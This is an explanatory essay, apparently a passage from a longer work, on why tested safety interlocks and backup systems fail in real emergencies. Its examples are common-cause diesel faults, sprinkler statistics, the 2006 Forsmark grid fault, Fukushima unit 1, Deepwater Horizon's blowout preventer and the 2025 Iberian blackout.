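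Tests and maintenance revealed 130 of the 224 events, real demands revealed eight, and staff discovered another 34 from control room instruments or while walking round the plant. The database does not record how the remaining 52 were discovered. The agency suggests that the low number from real demands means periodic tests are relatively good at finding diesel faults. That may be right, but real demands are rare, so they would reveal few faults in any case.

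Tests seem to have been less effective at finding the worst events. Of the 16 complete failures with a known method of discovery, seven were found outside tests and maintenance, compared with 42 of 172 for all events. With only 16 cases, the difference could be due to chance.

The λT/2 formula fits the causes of the severe events poorly, because it describes faults that appear at random over time, as faults from ageing parts might. In 39 of the 224 events, two or more generators failed completely. Deficiencies in operation, such as wrong procedures, poor training or careless work, caused 26 of those 39 events, but only 94 of the 224 overall. The agency's analysts attributed 12 events to insufficient attention to ageing parts, and none of these was among the 39.

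A later study, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Provision Against Common-cause Failures by Improving Testing* (2022), examined common-cause faults that normal tests could not have found, either because the tests were too narrow or because no suitable test existed. It covers pumps, valves and other equipment as well as diesels. The sample was 59 events at the draft stage, according to a project presentation, *Recent Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*. Deficient procedures were the root cause in 58 per cent of cases. The analysts attributed none of the cases to the test interval, which is the easiest part of the formula for an operator to change.

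### Sprinklers that someone had turned off

A fire sprinkler is much simpler than a diesel generator. In a common design, heat breaks a small glass bulb, which releases the water. The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) collects records of real fires, so its figures measure how sprinklers perform in emergencies rather than in tests. NFPA Journal (2022) reports that between 2015 and 2019, sprinklers operated in 92 per cent of the fires large enough to activate them. When they operated, they controlled the fire in 96 per cent of cases, giving an overall success rate of 88 per cent.

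Most failures had little to do with the sprinkler head. NFPA (2017) reported that someone had shut off the system in 59 per cent of failures to operate and had intervened by hand in another 17 per cent. Lack of maintenance accounted for 10 per cent, damaged parts for 7 per cent, and a system unsuited to the type of fire for 7 per cent. Sprinklers failed to operate in about 8 per cent of fires, so they failed because the system was shut off in about one fire in 21, and because of damaged parts in about one in 180.

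The pattern has changed little. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners* gives an overall success rate of 89 per cent and attributes 61 per cent of failures to someone having shut off the system. Its figures seem to come from the edition of the statistics covering 2017 to 2021, described in NFPA Journal (2024). A yearly flow test shows that the supply valve was open that day. If a plumber closes it a week later and forgets to reopen it, the building has no protection until somebody notices. A switch that raises an alarm whenever the valve is closed would reduce this risk more than a better sprinkler head would.

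English records show that the measured reliability of sprinklers depends on what counts as a failure. The *Optimal Sprinkler Report* (2019) covers fires from 2011/12 to 2015/16 and gives reasons for 879 cases in which a sprinkler system was present but did not operate. Only 57 of those systems should have worked, and the report puts reliability at 94 per cent. It separately lists 18 systems that someone had turned off. In another 370 cases, the fire was in a part of the building that the system did not cover. Those sprinklers had not malfunctioned and would have passed an ordinary test, but they gave no protection where the fire was.

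### How a faulty system can pass

In a typical routine test, staff check a diesel generator's oil, lubricate and warm the engine, start it, connect it to a healthy grid and add load gradually. They shut it down after an hour or more and test the next generator another day. In a real power failure, the engine has to start without this preparation, pick up large pumps in quick succession and run until the grid returns. American plants also simulate a loss of grid power while the reactor is shut down for refuelling. This test is closer to an emergency, but plants run it only once every 18 months to two years.

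Preparing for a test can remove the fault that technicians are looking for. When a relief valve's disc has stuck to its seat, the first lift may free it. If a technician lifts the valve once to loosen it and records only the second result, the report will show no fault.

A test in mild weather can also miss a weakness. The Nuclear Energy Agency's diesel study identifies nine events in which a set of generators had long been unable to do its job. Many involved cold weather, poor ventilation or too little cooling water. At one plant, designers had chosen three generators that were too small for the full emergency load, a mistake that a test with a lighter load would not have revealed. The owner had to replace all three.

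Testing one component at a time hides demands on shared supplies. In one ICDE event, three diesels relied on two air compressors for starting. Both compressors developed faults, and the air pressure was too low to start the diesels. If each diesel uses the same amount of air, a test of one diesel draws only a third of the air needed to start all three in an emergency. Testing all three together would be more realistic, but a crew that makes a mistake on one diesel may repeat it on the others the same day.

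During most tests, the plant's own electricity is steady. In another ICDE event, electromagnetic interference from switching transformers on or off falsely triggered the diesels' overspeed protection. Operators are likely to switch transformers when the grid is in trouble, which is also when they need the diesels. Disturbed power also caused two of the four diesels at Forsmark to fail in 2006. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had chosen a speed switch unsuited to its emergency diesels. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC linked the error to a failure to learn from experience about weaknesses in the plant's direct-current supply.

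Staff know when a test will start and have the procedure in front of them. In one real loss of grid power in the ICDE records, operators mistakenly shut down two diesels, then switched the supply back to the grid without resetting the reactor's shutdown system. Both diesels became unavailable. Nobody had trained the operators for a loss of the grid combined with a reactor shutdown. A test that checks only whether an engine starts cannot reveal this kind of gap in training.

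### Harm from testing

Testing takes protection out of service. According to the industry averages in Ma's study, the main group of American diesels was out of service for testing or maintenance 1.5 per cent of the time. That is about seven times the chance that a diesel fails to start, although some of this time goes on repairs that would have been needed anyway.

The pressure interlock from earlier shows the trade-off. If the technician has to bypass it for d hours during each test, and the test is otherwise perfect, the average probability of failure on demand becomes

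λT/2 + d/T.

If each test bypasses the interlock for two hours, the average probability that it is unavailable is about 0.009 with yearly testing and 0.012 with weekly testing. Weekly testing is worse because the interlock spends more time switched off. The best interval is √(2d/λ), where d is the bypass time and λ is the failure rate. This is about two months and lowers the probability to about 0.003. Operators can avoid some of the added risk from bypassing by testing only when the plant is shut down or by keeping a second channel in service.

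Tests also cause wear. Bringing a cold diesel to full speed within ten seconds is hard on the engine, and in 1984 the NRC proposed that American plants do it less often. Warming the engine first reduces the wear but makes the test less like an emergency. Too little use can also cause trouble, and in one ICDE event it had jammed a speed regulator.

A technician may also leave the equipment in the wrong state. If the technician forgets to remove the bypass after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, the mistake adds 0.01 to the probability of failure on demand. This is more than the 0.0088 from hidden faults in the yearly example, and changing the test interval would not reduce it.

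The ICDE records contain several mistakes of this kind. At one plant, poor procedures for testing the control equipment left both diesels unable to start automatically. At another, an operator reset relays incorrectly, so the diesels could start but not pick up the load. In a third case, an error in a routine test procedure caused a diesel to fail. Fourteen months later nobody had corrected the procedure, and the failure recurred. Mistakes made before an emergency that disable every backup are common enough that the Nuclear Energy Agency devoted a report to them, *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause Pre-Initiator Human Failure Events* (2025).

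As a common precaution, a second person checks the equipment after a test. This catches the first person's slips, but not errors in instructions that both follow. In one ICDE event, the procedure wrongly required staff to lock out the automatic start of both diesels, so a checker who followed it would have confirmed the lockout. The Nuclear Energy Agency's study of testing recommends checking the procedures as well as confirming after each test that the equipment can work. It also found that news of similar faults at other reactors had helped staff discover hidden failures that their own tests had missed.

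## The Forsmark grid fault of 2006

The Forsmark 1 reactor, on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm, had four emergency power channels, A to D, and needed only two to handle any disturbance. Each channel had a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses a battery to keep instruments and controls running without a break. On 25 July 2006, with the reactor at full power, a short circuit outside the plant disabled channels A and B together. The core stayed covered with water and no radioactive material escaped, but the event exposed several latent faults within a minute.

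### From the switchyard to the diesels

The short circuit happened in a 400-kilovolt switchyard belonging to Svenska Kraftnät, the national grid operator. During maintenance, a switch opened at the wrong moment and an arc formed between two of the three phases. According to KSU (2007), the Swedish nuclear plants' training company, workers had misjudged whether the job needed an interlock. With the interlock in place, the switchyard's main protection would have isolated the short circuit in a tenth of a second, and the disturbance would have been too mild to affect the emergency supplies.

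Instead, backup protection had to clear the fault, which took longer. The appendix to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2009 report describes what followed. The short circuit pulled the voltage down, so the plant's generators automatically strengthened their magnetic fields to raise it again. Circuit breakers then disconnected the plant from the 400-kilovolt grid. This removed the short circuit while the fields were still strong, so the voltage inside the plant jumped to about 120 per cent of normal.

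A UPS contains a rectifier, which turns alternating current into direct current and charges the battery, and an inverter, which turns direct current back into alternating current for the instruments. If the rectifiers had shut down first, the inverters could have continued on battery power, but the inverters had the lower trip setting. Two seconds after the short circuit, the rectifiers and inverters in channels A and B had all shut down.

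An automatic bypass later connected channel A's instruments directly to the plant's ordinary supply, which was also failing. Its frequency was falling because the turbines were slowing down. Wämundson (2016), in *Operational Events in Off-Site Power System*, explains that relays should have disconnected the generators at 47.5 hertz. The plant could then have switched quickly to its second grid connection, a 70-kilovolt line. The relays did not act in time, and at 47 hertz other relays cut off the busbars, the heavy conductors that fed the emergency equipment. The loss of voltage started the diesels.

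All four diesels started, but only those in channels C and D connected to their busbars. Before a diesel could connect, a sensor had to confirm that the engine was running at the right speed. The sensor took its power from the UPS network, which now depended on the same busbar. In channels A and B, the sensor therefore had no power, and the diesel that would have supplied it could not connect.

Within 45 seconds of the short circuit, the 70-kilovolt line was supplying the plant's ordinary busbars, but the emergency busbars in channels A and B had no power for another 21 minutes.

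### Relief valves and the control room

The instruments that measured pressure and water level in the reactor also had four channels, and the protection system acted when any two sent a signal to act. When channels A and B lost power, their signals dropped to zero, and the logic treated each dead channel as a signal to act. This fail-safe principle worked as intended for shutting down the reactor.

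Relief valves also opened on the same principle, letting out more steam than the shut-down reactor needed to release. The pumps in channels C and D could not replace the water fast enough while the pressure was high, so the water level fell from 4.0 to 1.9 metres above the top of the core. As the pressure dropped, larger pumps in the same two channels could inject water, and the level began to recover.

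Forsmark's designers had considered the loss of one channel but not of two. In some plants, losing a single power supply could affect two channels. In 1992, staff at Millstone 2 in the United States realised that its four instrument channels drew power from only two supplies, so losing one supply would produce two false calls for action. The NRC described the problem in a notice and asked American operators to check for it. In 2009, three years after the Forsmark fault, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency was still unsure whether every country had done something comparable.

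The power loss also blanked screens in the control room and removed the position signals for half of the control rods. Operators had to infer from neutron detectors that the reactor had shut down. After 22 minutes they noticed that the ordinary busbars had power, and closed the breakers connecting them to the dead emergency busbars. KSU instead says the operators connected the two diesels. Eight minutes later the water level had passed 4.7 metres. KSU credits simulator training, in which staff had practised similar situations.

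The plant's owner and the Swedish regulator jointly assessed how much worse the event could have been. If all four channels had failed, operators could still have restored power from the ordinary busbars well before the core suffered damage. If the 70-kilovolt line had also been dead, they would have had 40 to 60 minutes to find another supply, and some fuel damage might have followed. A meltdown would have been very probable after eight hours without power. Much of the safety margin therefore came from the 70-kilovolt line, a second grid connection that the short circuit had left intact. Another backup source at the switchyard was unavailable that day because its control system had lost its own power supply.

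### Why two channels survived

All four channels had the same type of UPS and the same dependence between the UPS and the diesel. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says channels C and D survived by "pure chance", because of small random variations in their protective settings. In the common-cause calculation given earlier, this kind of weakness is in the shared part of the failure probability, which adding identical channels does not reduce.

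The supplier, AEG, reported that the units had responded differently because the voltage or the distortion of its waveform had differed slightly between channels. Hans-Peter Nee, a professor of power electronics at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reviewed the report for Forsmark three weeks after the event. In his *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006), he found this explanation unlikely because the voltage had fallen by half for 300 milliseconds, which any of the units should have recognised as abnormal. Running from the battery would then have been safer than running from the disturbed grid. Nee wanted AEG to explain why the undervoltage protection had detected the dip in two units and not in the other two.

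Later accounts do not fully explain why the shared weakness spared two of the diesels. KSU thought that small differences in the circuits had probably given channels C and D a milder surge. Duchac and Noël (2011), in *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems*, wrote that nobody knew the reason. The two diesels were spared because their UPS units kept working, but that leaves open why those units did. The agency's explanation is plausible, although its report does not give the individual settings that would confirm it.

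Wämundson concludes that the UPS units tripped because the voltage fell and then rose so quickly, not because of its absolute level. If so, a technician could hold a UPS at a steady 120 per cent of normal voltage and find nothing wrong. AEG's tests after the event covered 85 to 110 per cent, and the overvoltage protection worked as expected throughout that range. Those tests could not show how the units would behave in the disturbance that had tripped them.

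Nee supported AEG's proposal to change the trip settings, but only after a detailed study of the consequences, because a setting that would have saved channels A and B in July 2006 might cause trouble in one of the many other possible kinds of grid fault.

### The tests that nobody did

The UPS weakness dated from 1993, when Forsmark 1 replaced its rotating machines with solid-state electronics. In the rotating machines, an electric motor drove a generator, and the heavy spinning rotor hardly responded to a brief dip or surge, so the equipment it supplied was well protected. The solid-state units needed less maintenance but could pass on or react to rapid changes in voltage. The plant adopted the supplier's recommended trip settings. Engineers did not analyse the worst surge the plant might produce, and nobody tested the new units against one.

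The slow relays dated from 2005. In a three-phase supply, the voltage peaks in each phase in turn. The old underfrequency relays worked whatever the order of the phases, but the new ones needed the correct order. Installers checked the order by reading the markings on the wiring, and the markings were wrong. Wämundson traces the error to the construction of the plant, when someone crossed two of the phases. The error made no difference for about 25 years. An electrical measurement when the new relays were installed would have revealed it.

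An ordinary diesel test could not have exposed the speed sensor's dependence on the UPS, because the UPS would have been working during the test. To find it, staff would have had to start a diesel with the UPS output switched off. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says more generally that periodic tests should put connected systems, including control power, in the state they would be in during a real emergency.

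Another plant of very similar design had already found and removed the dependence. Duchac and Noël think that Forsmark's staff probably did not know this, and suggest that reactor designers notify all affected owners when plants share a defect, as aircraft manufacturers do. They also note that engineers spent several months testing the electrical systems when nuclear plants were new, but now often spend only hours testing them after a modification.

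The regulator, the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI), found a management problem behind these technical mistakes. According to SKI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), the company had not followed its own management system when making and testing technical changes. SKI withdrew its earlier favourable opinion of Forsmark and placed the plant under special supervision. During the supervision, SKI refused to begin the safety review the company needed to raise the reactors' power.

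SKI had also kept three other reactors with partly similar equipment shut until their owners investigated. Forsmark 1 and 2 received permission to restart on 28 September 2006, on condition that the company study every major grid disturbance that could spread into the plant. Oskarshamn 1, which needed larger changes to its emergency power system, stayed shut until January 2007.

Forsmark's list of 60 actions included moving the diesels' critical controls to a direct-current supply that did not depend on the UPS inverters. Engineers also coordinated the rectifier and inverter settings, added fast overvoltage protection and gave important control room equipment duplicate power supplies. They analysed and tested how other electrical equipment, mostly rectifiers, responded to sudden voltage changes.

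### The 120 per cent assumption

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's task group then found that engineering standards used by designers in several countries commonly assumed voltage would not exceed about 120 per cent of normal. One American standard required UPS testing only up to that figure. Another advised that an alarm, without automatic disconnection, was generally enough for an overvoltage because the only expected harm was a gradual shortening of component life.

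A designer who followed these standards had no reason to ask what would happen above the ceiling. The surge at Forsmark barely reached it. Duchac and Noël give a peak of 118 per cent. The ceiling alone therefore does not explain why the units tripped. How fast the voltage changed and the order of the trip settings also matter. But the task group warned that faults in switchyards and generators could produce surges of 110 to 200 per cent, depending on the plant.

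Designers had paid much more attention to lightning. A lightning surge is brief, and devices called surge arresters can divert it. A surge from a generator lasts much longer, and an arrester cannot simply absorb it because the generator keeps supplying energy. A standard test pulse for lightning lasts about 50 microseconds. Equipment can pass that test and still be vulnerable to a smaller surge that lasts a tenth of a second.

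The task group found a related gap in failure modes and effects analysis, a method in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and the consequences of each failure. The American guide to this method concentrated on two conditions for a power supply, on and off. A supply at 120 per cent of its normal voltage fits neither. Analysing such conditions would require simulating how voltage and current spread through the plant, and the group found a lack of suitable simulation models checked against real events.

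Emergency procedures were similarly limited. They covered a complete blackout, but otherwise generally assumed the loss of only one electrical board or channel. When staff at a Belgian plant examined the loss of two out of three regulated supplies, they found the situation hard to manage and had to write a new procedure.

Instead of proposing a higher ceiling, the task group recommended that every plant work out its own range of possible surges, because the worst surge depends on the plant's generators and wiring. The range was to include cases where a protective device fails or acts late. This would have covered the combination at Forsmark, where a short circuit coincided with a fault in the switchyard's protection. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems* (2013) adds that neither redundancy nor diversity can correct an incomplete design basis. Four channels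 that meet the same inadequate specification may all fail in the same surge.

The task group estimated that it would take three to five years to agree on and publish a revision of the standards. Even then, the revision might not affect existing plants unless a national regulator made it compulsory.

### Olkiluoto, Byron and Forsmark 3

On 30 May 2008, less than two years after Forsmark, the Olkiluoto 1 reactor in Finland had a larger voltage surge. The reactor was returning to full power after its yearly maintenance when the system controlling the generator's magnetic field malfunctioned and raised the generator's voltage to 125 per cent of normal. According to Wämundson, a protective relay then disconnected the plant from the 400-kilovolt grid, as designed. Without the grid connection, the voltage on the plant's internal busbars rose to about 150 per cent for 150 milliseconds. The reactor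 shut down automatically, and after two seconds without power the plant switched to another grid line.

This fault started in the plant's own generator, so it came from outside the safety systems but inside the plant. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, some reviews after 2006 considered only short circuits in the switchyard, and so would not have covered it, while others also considered generator faults. The French utility EDF suggested also studying a generator fault and a grid fault occurring at the same time. The task group could not assess how likely that combination was.

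Olkiluoto's engineers simulated what would happen if the generator's voltage regulator failed and drove the voltage to its maximum. They then added overvoltage protection at several points and a shutdown signal for high voltage combined with a strong generator field.

A different weakness was an open phase, the loss of one or two of the supply's three phases. Motors may then keep running on the unbalanced supply and overheat. Wämundson notes that the industry had somewhat overlooked this fault until it occurred at Byron 2 in Illinois on 30 January 2012 and at Forsmark 3 on 30 May 2013. There had been a smaller warning in 2008 at Ringhals, another Swedish plant, when unbalanced voltage stopped a machine for cleaning reactor water. Engineers traced the problem to one faulty pole of a circuit breaker.

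At Forsmark 3, the reactor was shut down for maintenance and staff were testing the generator's control system. The test accidentally sent a trip signal to a circuit breaker, and only two of its three poles opened. The protection for the emergency busbars used a combined measure of all three phases and disconnected the grid only if that measure fell below 65 per cent. It did not fall that far, so the diesels did not take over. The control room displays did not show the imbalance because they all showed the voltage between the same pair of phases. An experienced operator heard that something was wrong, and staff disconnected the emergency busbars from the grid by hand. The 70-kilovolt line that had helped Forsmark 1 in 2006 was out of service for rebuilding.

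By the time of the 2013 event, Forsmark had spent years studying grid disturbances and testing equipment against them, but it still had no protection against unbalanced voltage. It began installing some afterward. Wämundson recommends a broader rule, "withstand or isolate", under which equipment must either tolerate a disturbance or be disconnected before the disturbance can harm it.

He also recommends that separate people repeat important electrical analyses. Engineers often reuse data and relay settings from an earlier study, sometimes from another reactor, and several reviewers may approve the new report without questioning them. One mistaken assumption can then affect every channel at a plant, and several plants at once.

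## Accident reports from Fukushima, Deepwater Horizon and the 2025 Iberian blackout

At Forsmark, two of the four power channels kept working and the reactor core stayed intact. In the next three cases, the protection did not prevent a disaster, and official investigators took between nine months and four years to explain why. For each case, this section describes what the interlock was for, what people had tested, what happened on the day, and which untested assumption proved wrong.

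### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1

Unit 1, the oldest reactor at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast, had two isolation condensers to cool it after a shutdown. Each was a large tank of water, higher than the reactor, with pipes running through it. Steam rose from the reactor into the pipes, condensed as it gave up its heat to the tank, and flowed back down by gravity. The system needed no pumps, and the tanks held enough water for about eight hours of cooling.

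Each condenser's pipes had four valves, two inside the reactor's containment and two outside. Operators normally left three open and used the fourth to start and stop the cooling. A broken pipe outside the containment would have released radioactive steam, so the designers added a circuit that closed the valves if it detected a break. The circuit treated a loss of its own control power as a break. This made the design fail-safe against leaks, but a power failure could shut off the cooling.

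When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the grid supply, the Unit 1 reactor shut down, the diesels started and both condensers came on automatically. The condensers cooled the reactor faster than the limit of 55 degrees Celsius an hour, so operators stopped both and then switched one on and off. They had just switched it off again when the tsunami flooded the diesels, switchboards and batteries. Unit 1 lost AC and DC power, and the control room lost its instruments and valve indicators.

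The *Interim Report* (2011) of the Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations concluded that the loss of control power had triggered the closing signal and that the condensers did almost nothing after the flood. When some battery power returned at 18:18, lamps showed that two valves on one condenser were closed. Operators had closed only one of them before the tsunami, which suggested that the automatic signal had closed the other. They opened both valves and saw a little steam. When it stopped, they feared that the tank had run dry and closed one of the valves again.

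The committee found that nobody on the shift had ever actually operated an isolation condenser. Older colleagues had told them that steam would roar out of two vents in the wall. That afternoon, staff outside saw only faint steam, and staff in the plant's emergency centre took it as a sign that the condenser was running. Staff there and at the company's headquarters did not recognise that a loss of control power should have closed the valves. The mistake lasted most of the evening and delayed other efforts to cool the reactor, whose core melted.

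A routine valve check with the power working could not have exposed this weakness. Staff would have had to disconnect the control power, or trace the effects of losing it on the circuit diagram. Running the condenser occasionally would also have shown operators what normal steam looked like.

The assumption that direct current would always be available failed at Fukushima. Japanese guidelines did not require designers to consider a long loss of alternating current, on the assumption that the grid or the diesel generators would soon return. The plant had no procedure for losing both alternating and direct current. The tsunami was a more severe version of a listed fault. The company's latest assessment allowed for a wave of about 6 metres. The ground around unit 1 was 10 metres above the sea, but the water reached about 15 metres in places.

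### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon were temporarily sealing the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. The cement at the bottom of the well failed to hold back the oil and gas, which rose to the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The last physical barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed.

Some of these valves close around the drill pipe and seal the gap outside it. Another, the blind shear ram, has two blades that cut through the pipe and then close off the whole well. The crew could operate the ram with a button, but it also had an automatic trigger, the deadman, in case a disaster cut the rig off from the preventer. The deadman acted when the preventer had lost all three of the following: electrical power and signals from the rig, communication between its two control pods, and hydraulic pressure. The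 pods, called blue and yellow, each contained two computers, and any one of the four was supposed to be able to close the ram. Like the compressed-air lift brake described earlier, the deadman depended on a stored supply, in this case batteries and pressurised fluid.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) reconstructs what happened next. At about 21:43 the crew closed one of the upper valves, but it leaked. Four minutes later they closed at least one pipe ram, a stronger type of valve, and stopped the flow from the well. But oil and gas already above the preventer kept rising, and the first explosions came at about 21:49. The explosions probably triggered the deadman by cutting the power, communication and hydraulic lines.

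The blue pod could not respond because its 27-volt battery had gone flat some time before the accident. Missing or disconnected wires had falsely indicated that the rig was no longer supplying power and signals, so the pod switched to the battery and kept checking for a loss of hydraulic pressure until the charge ran out.

The yellow pod had a different wiring fault. To close the ram, it had to open a small valve by passing current through either of two coils, which pulled up a plunger. Someone had wired the coils so that their magnetic fields opposed each other, and with both working, the plunger would have stayed down. But one of the pod's computers had a weak 9-volt battery, which had probably failed in the cold water. Only the other coil received current, so the valve opened.

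The ram began to close, but the drill pipe had buckled off centre. Part of it lay outside the blades, so the ram squeezed and punctured the pipe without cutting through it. Oil began to flow again from a well that the crew had sealed minutes earlier.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that sealing the well had probably caused the buckling. When the pipe ram closed, the pressure inside the drill pipe rose far above the pressure outside. Every real pipe has slight bends, and the outer side of a bend has a larger area than the inner side, so a higher internal pressure bends the pipe further. Engineers knew of this effect, called effective compression, from other work in the oil industry, but had not recognised that it could occur after a well was successfully sealed.

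This account is not certain. Other investigators had argued that the deadman did not work on the night of the explosion and that the ram closed two days later, when engineers triggered it with a remotely operated vehicle. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had more test results than most of them, but it did not completely rule out the other explanations.

### Why earlier tests had missed the faults

Every week, BP, which was in charge of the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, tested the parts used in daily drilling. Neither American regulations nor recommended industry practice required a test of the deadman. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the faulty wiring in either pod would have failed the manufacturer's factory test. Nobody established when or how the blue pod's wiring became faulty.

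Testing the deadman might not have exposed its defects either. When investigators first tested the recovered preventer, the yellow pod closed the ram in all three attempts, despite its miswired valve. The first closure was late, apparently because the two coils opposed each other until the weak battery died. A technician who recorded only whether the ram closed would have passed the pod all three times. A test of a whole function can succeed even when some of its backup channels are dead. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned that the deadman tests introduced after the accident could still miss such defects.

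The investigators also had trouble with their own test equipment. Switches that were supposed to energise one coil energised both, and the setting for both energised only one, so the early results seemed to show that the miswired valve worked. Nobody detected the weak battery, either, until someone tested it under a realistic load.

Even perfect wiring would not have helped the ram cut an off-centre pipe. Its designers had assumed that the pipe would be centred, and a test with a centred pipe would have relied on the same assumption. The ram also could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch (17-centimetre) pipe that the crew had drilled with until 20 April, so the rig had been working without dependable emergency protection all that time.

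### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power from the grid. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the findings of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators in several European countries. ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission system operators, which run the high-voltage grids.

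The main automatic protection against a collapse was load shedding. If power stations suddenly produce less than customers use, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below 50 hertz. Relays then disconnect blocks of customers until supply and demand balance again, which keeps the power on for everyone else.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with a voltage problem. Grid operators control voltage through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage unless generators or coils called shunt reactors absorb it. Most of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so if their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

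In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to oscillate between parts of the European grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand.

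Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's 472-page report, reports that the voltage began to rise at 12:32:00 as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Generators then began to disconnect.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 megawatts |
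| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to neighbouring countries disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

Each generator had overvoltage protection, an interlock that disconnects it before high voltage can damage the equipment. But a disconnected generator stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for all the others, so interlocks that protected individual plants together brought down the grid. Spain at times allowed 435 kilovolts, compared with a normal upper limit of 420 elsewhere in Europe, and its rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules permitted,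 or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

Load shedding did what the rules required, as Power Magazine reports, but it could not stop the collapse. It responded to the falling frequency, and by then rising voltage had already disconnected at least 2,000 megawatts. Disconnecting customers also doesn't lower a high voltage, and can raise it further by leaving the lines more lightly loaded. The panel's simulations suggest that heavier spinning machinery, which slows a fall in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

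ENTSO-E describes the 2025 Iberian blackout as Europe's first caused by overvoltage, so it belongs among the faults that nobody had listed. A technician could have fed a falling frequency into every load-shedding relay in Spain and found nothing wrong, but this would not have tested the assumption that a dangerous disturbance would first appear as a shortage of power. The other weaknesses were easier to find beforehand. Comparing the generators' protection settings with the grid's permitted voltages could have shown how little margin there was.

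### Restarting the grid

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. A few can do a black start, which means they start from a battery or a small generator and then supply power to other stations.

In Spain, black starts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, according to Power Magazine. Those regions had to wait for power from neighbouring ones, while lines from France and Morocco supplied other parts of the country. ENTSO-E (2025) reports that Portugal's two black-start stations both failed at first, then started at 16:11 and 17:26 Spanish time, more than three and a half hours and nearly five hours after the blackout. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored just after midnight, and Spain's at about four in the morning.

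Starting a unit was difficult, and operators then had to keep each small restored network stable while solar plants they could not control came back on. Voice links also failed at power stations and local distribution companies, although the national grid operators' links kept working. A test of one station on an ordinary day, with working telephones, would have missed both problems. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years.

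Operators still restored power within a day, largely because France and Morocco still had power, much as the second grid line had helped Forsmark. The failed black starts would have mattered far more in a blackout that also covered the neighbouring countries.

### What accident reports can show

Accident investigations are good at showing how a safety system failed. A reliability table might record the failure of the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer as a single event, but investigators found two wiring faults, two dead batteries and a bent pipe, and worked out how they affected one another. Test designers can use this detail, for example by checking each coil separately and testing the batteries under load.

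In all three accidents, people had just done something reasonable that left the system more vulnerable. Fukushima's operators had stopped the condenser to respect a cooling limit, the Deepwater Horizon crew had sealed the well, and the Iberian grid operators had damped an oscillation. Tests of an interlock usually start from normal conditions, but the interlock may be needed a few minutes after somebody has dealt with a different problem.

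Some mechanisms remain unclear even after a long investigation. The Japanese parliament's commission did not rule out that the earthquake had caused a small leak in unit 1 before the tsunami, while the government's committee found no evidence of a leak that had affected the cooling. In Spain, the experts could not explain why some of the smaller wind and solar plants reduced their output or disconnected. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP and the preventer's manufacturer for data that might have settled one theory about the buckling, but neither company supplied it.

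### Missing successes and hindsight

Accident reports cannot show how often an interlock works. Suppose two designs of blowout preventer have each failed once in ten years. One has faced 20 emergencies and the other 2,000, so their failure rates are 1 in 20 and 1 in 2,000. The accident reports on the two failures may look equally alarming. To compare the designs, a reader needs to know how many emergencies each has faced, but those in which the preventer worked are often poorly recorded.

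The same gap makes it hard to judge which weaknesses matter. Investigators of a single accident can show that a fault contributed to it, but not how dangerous the fault usually is. Spain's wind and solar plants, for example, had absorbed reactive power in the same way on many days without a blackout. A weakness that appears in every accident report may be nearly as common in systems that never have an accident, so finding out whether it raises the risk requires comparing how often it occurs in both groups.

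Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. Those who were told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than those who read the same account without being told. An investigator who knows which valve failed can easily overestimate how clearly the earlier signs pointed to that failure.

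Fukushima shows how hard it is to allow for hindsight. In 2008 engineers at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, made a trial calculation that produced a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers regarded the scenario as hypothetical, asked for more research and built no new defences. The warning looks unmistakable after the 2011 tsunami, but judging the managers fairly means considering how many other alarming calculations the company had at the time, and how many of them proved wrong. Allowing for hindsight still does not excuse every decision, because the company had the calculation, and moving some batteries and switchboards to higher ground would have cost little compared with a meltdown.

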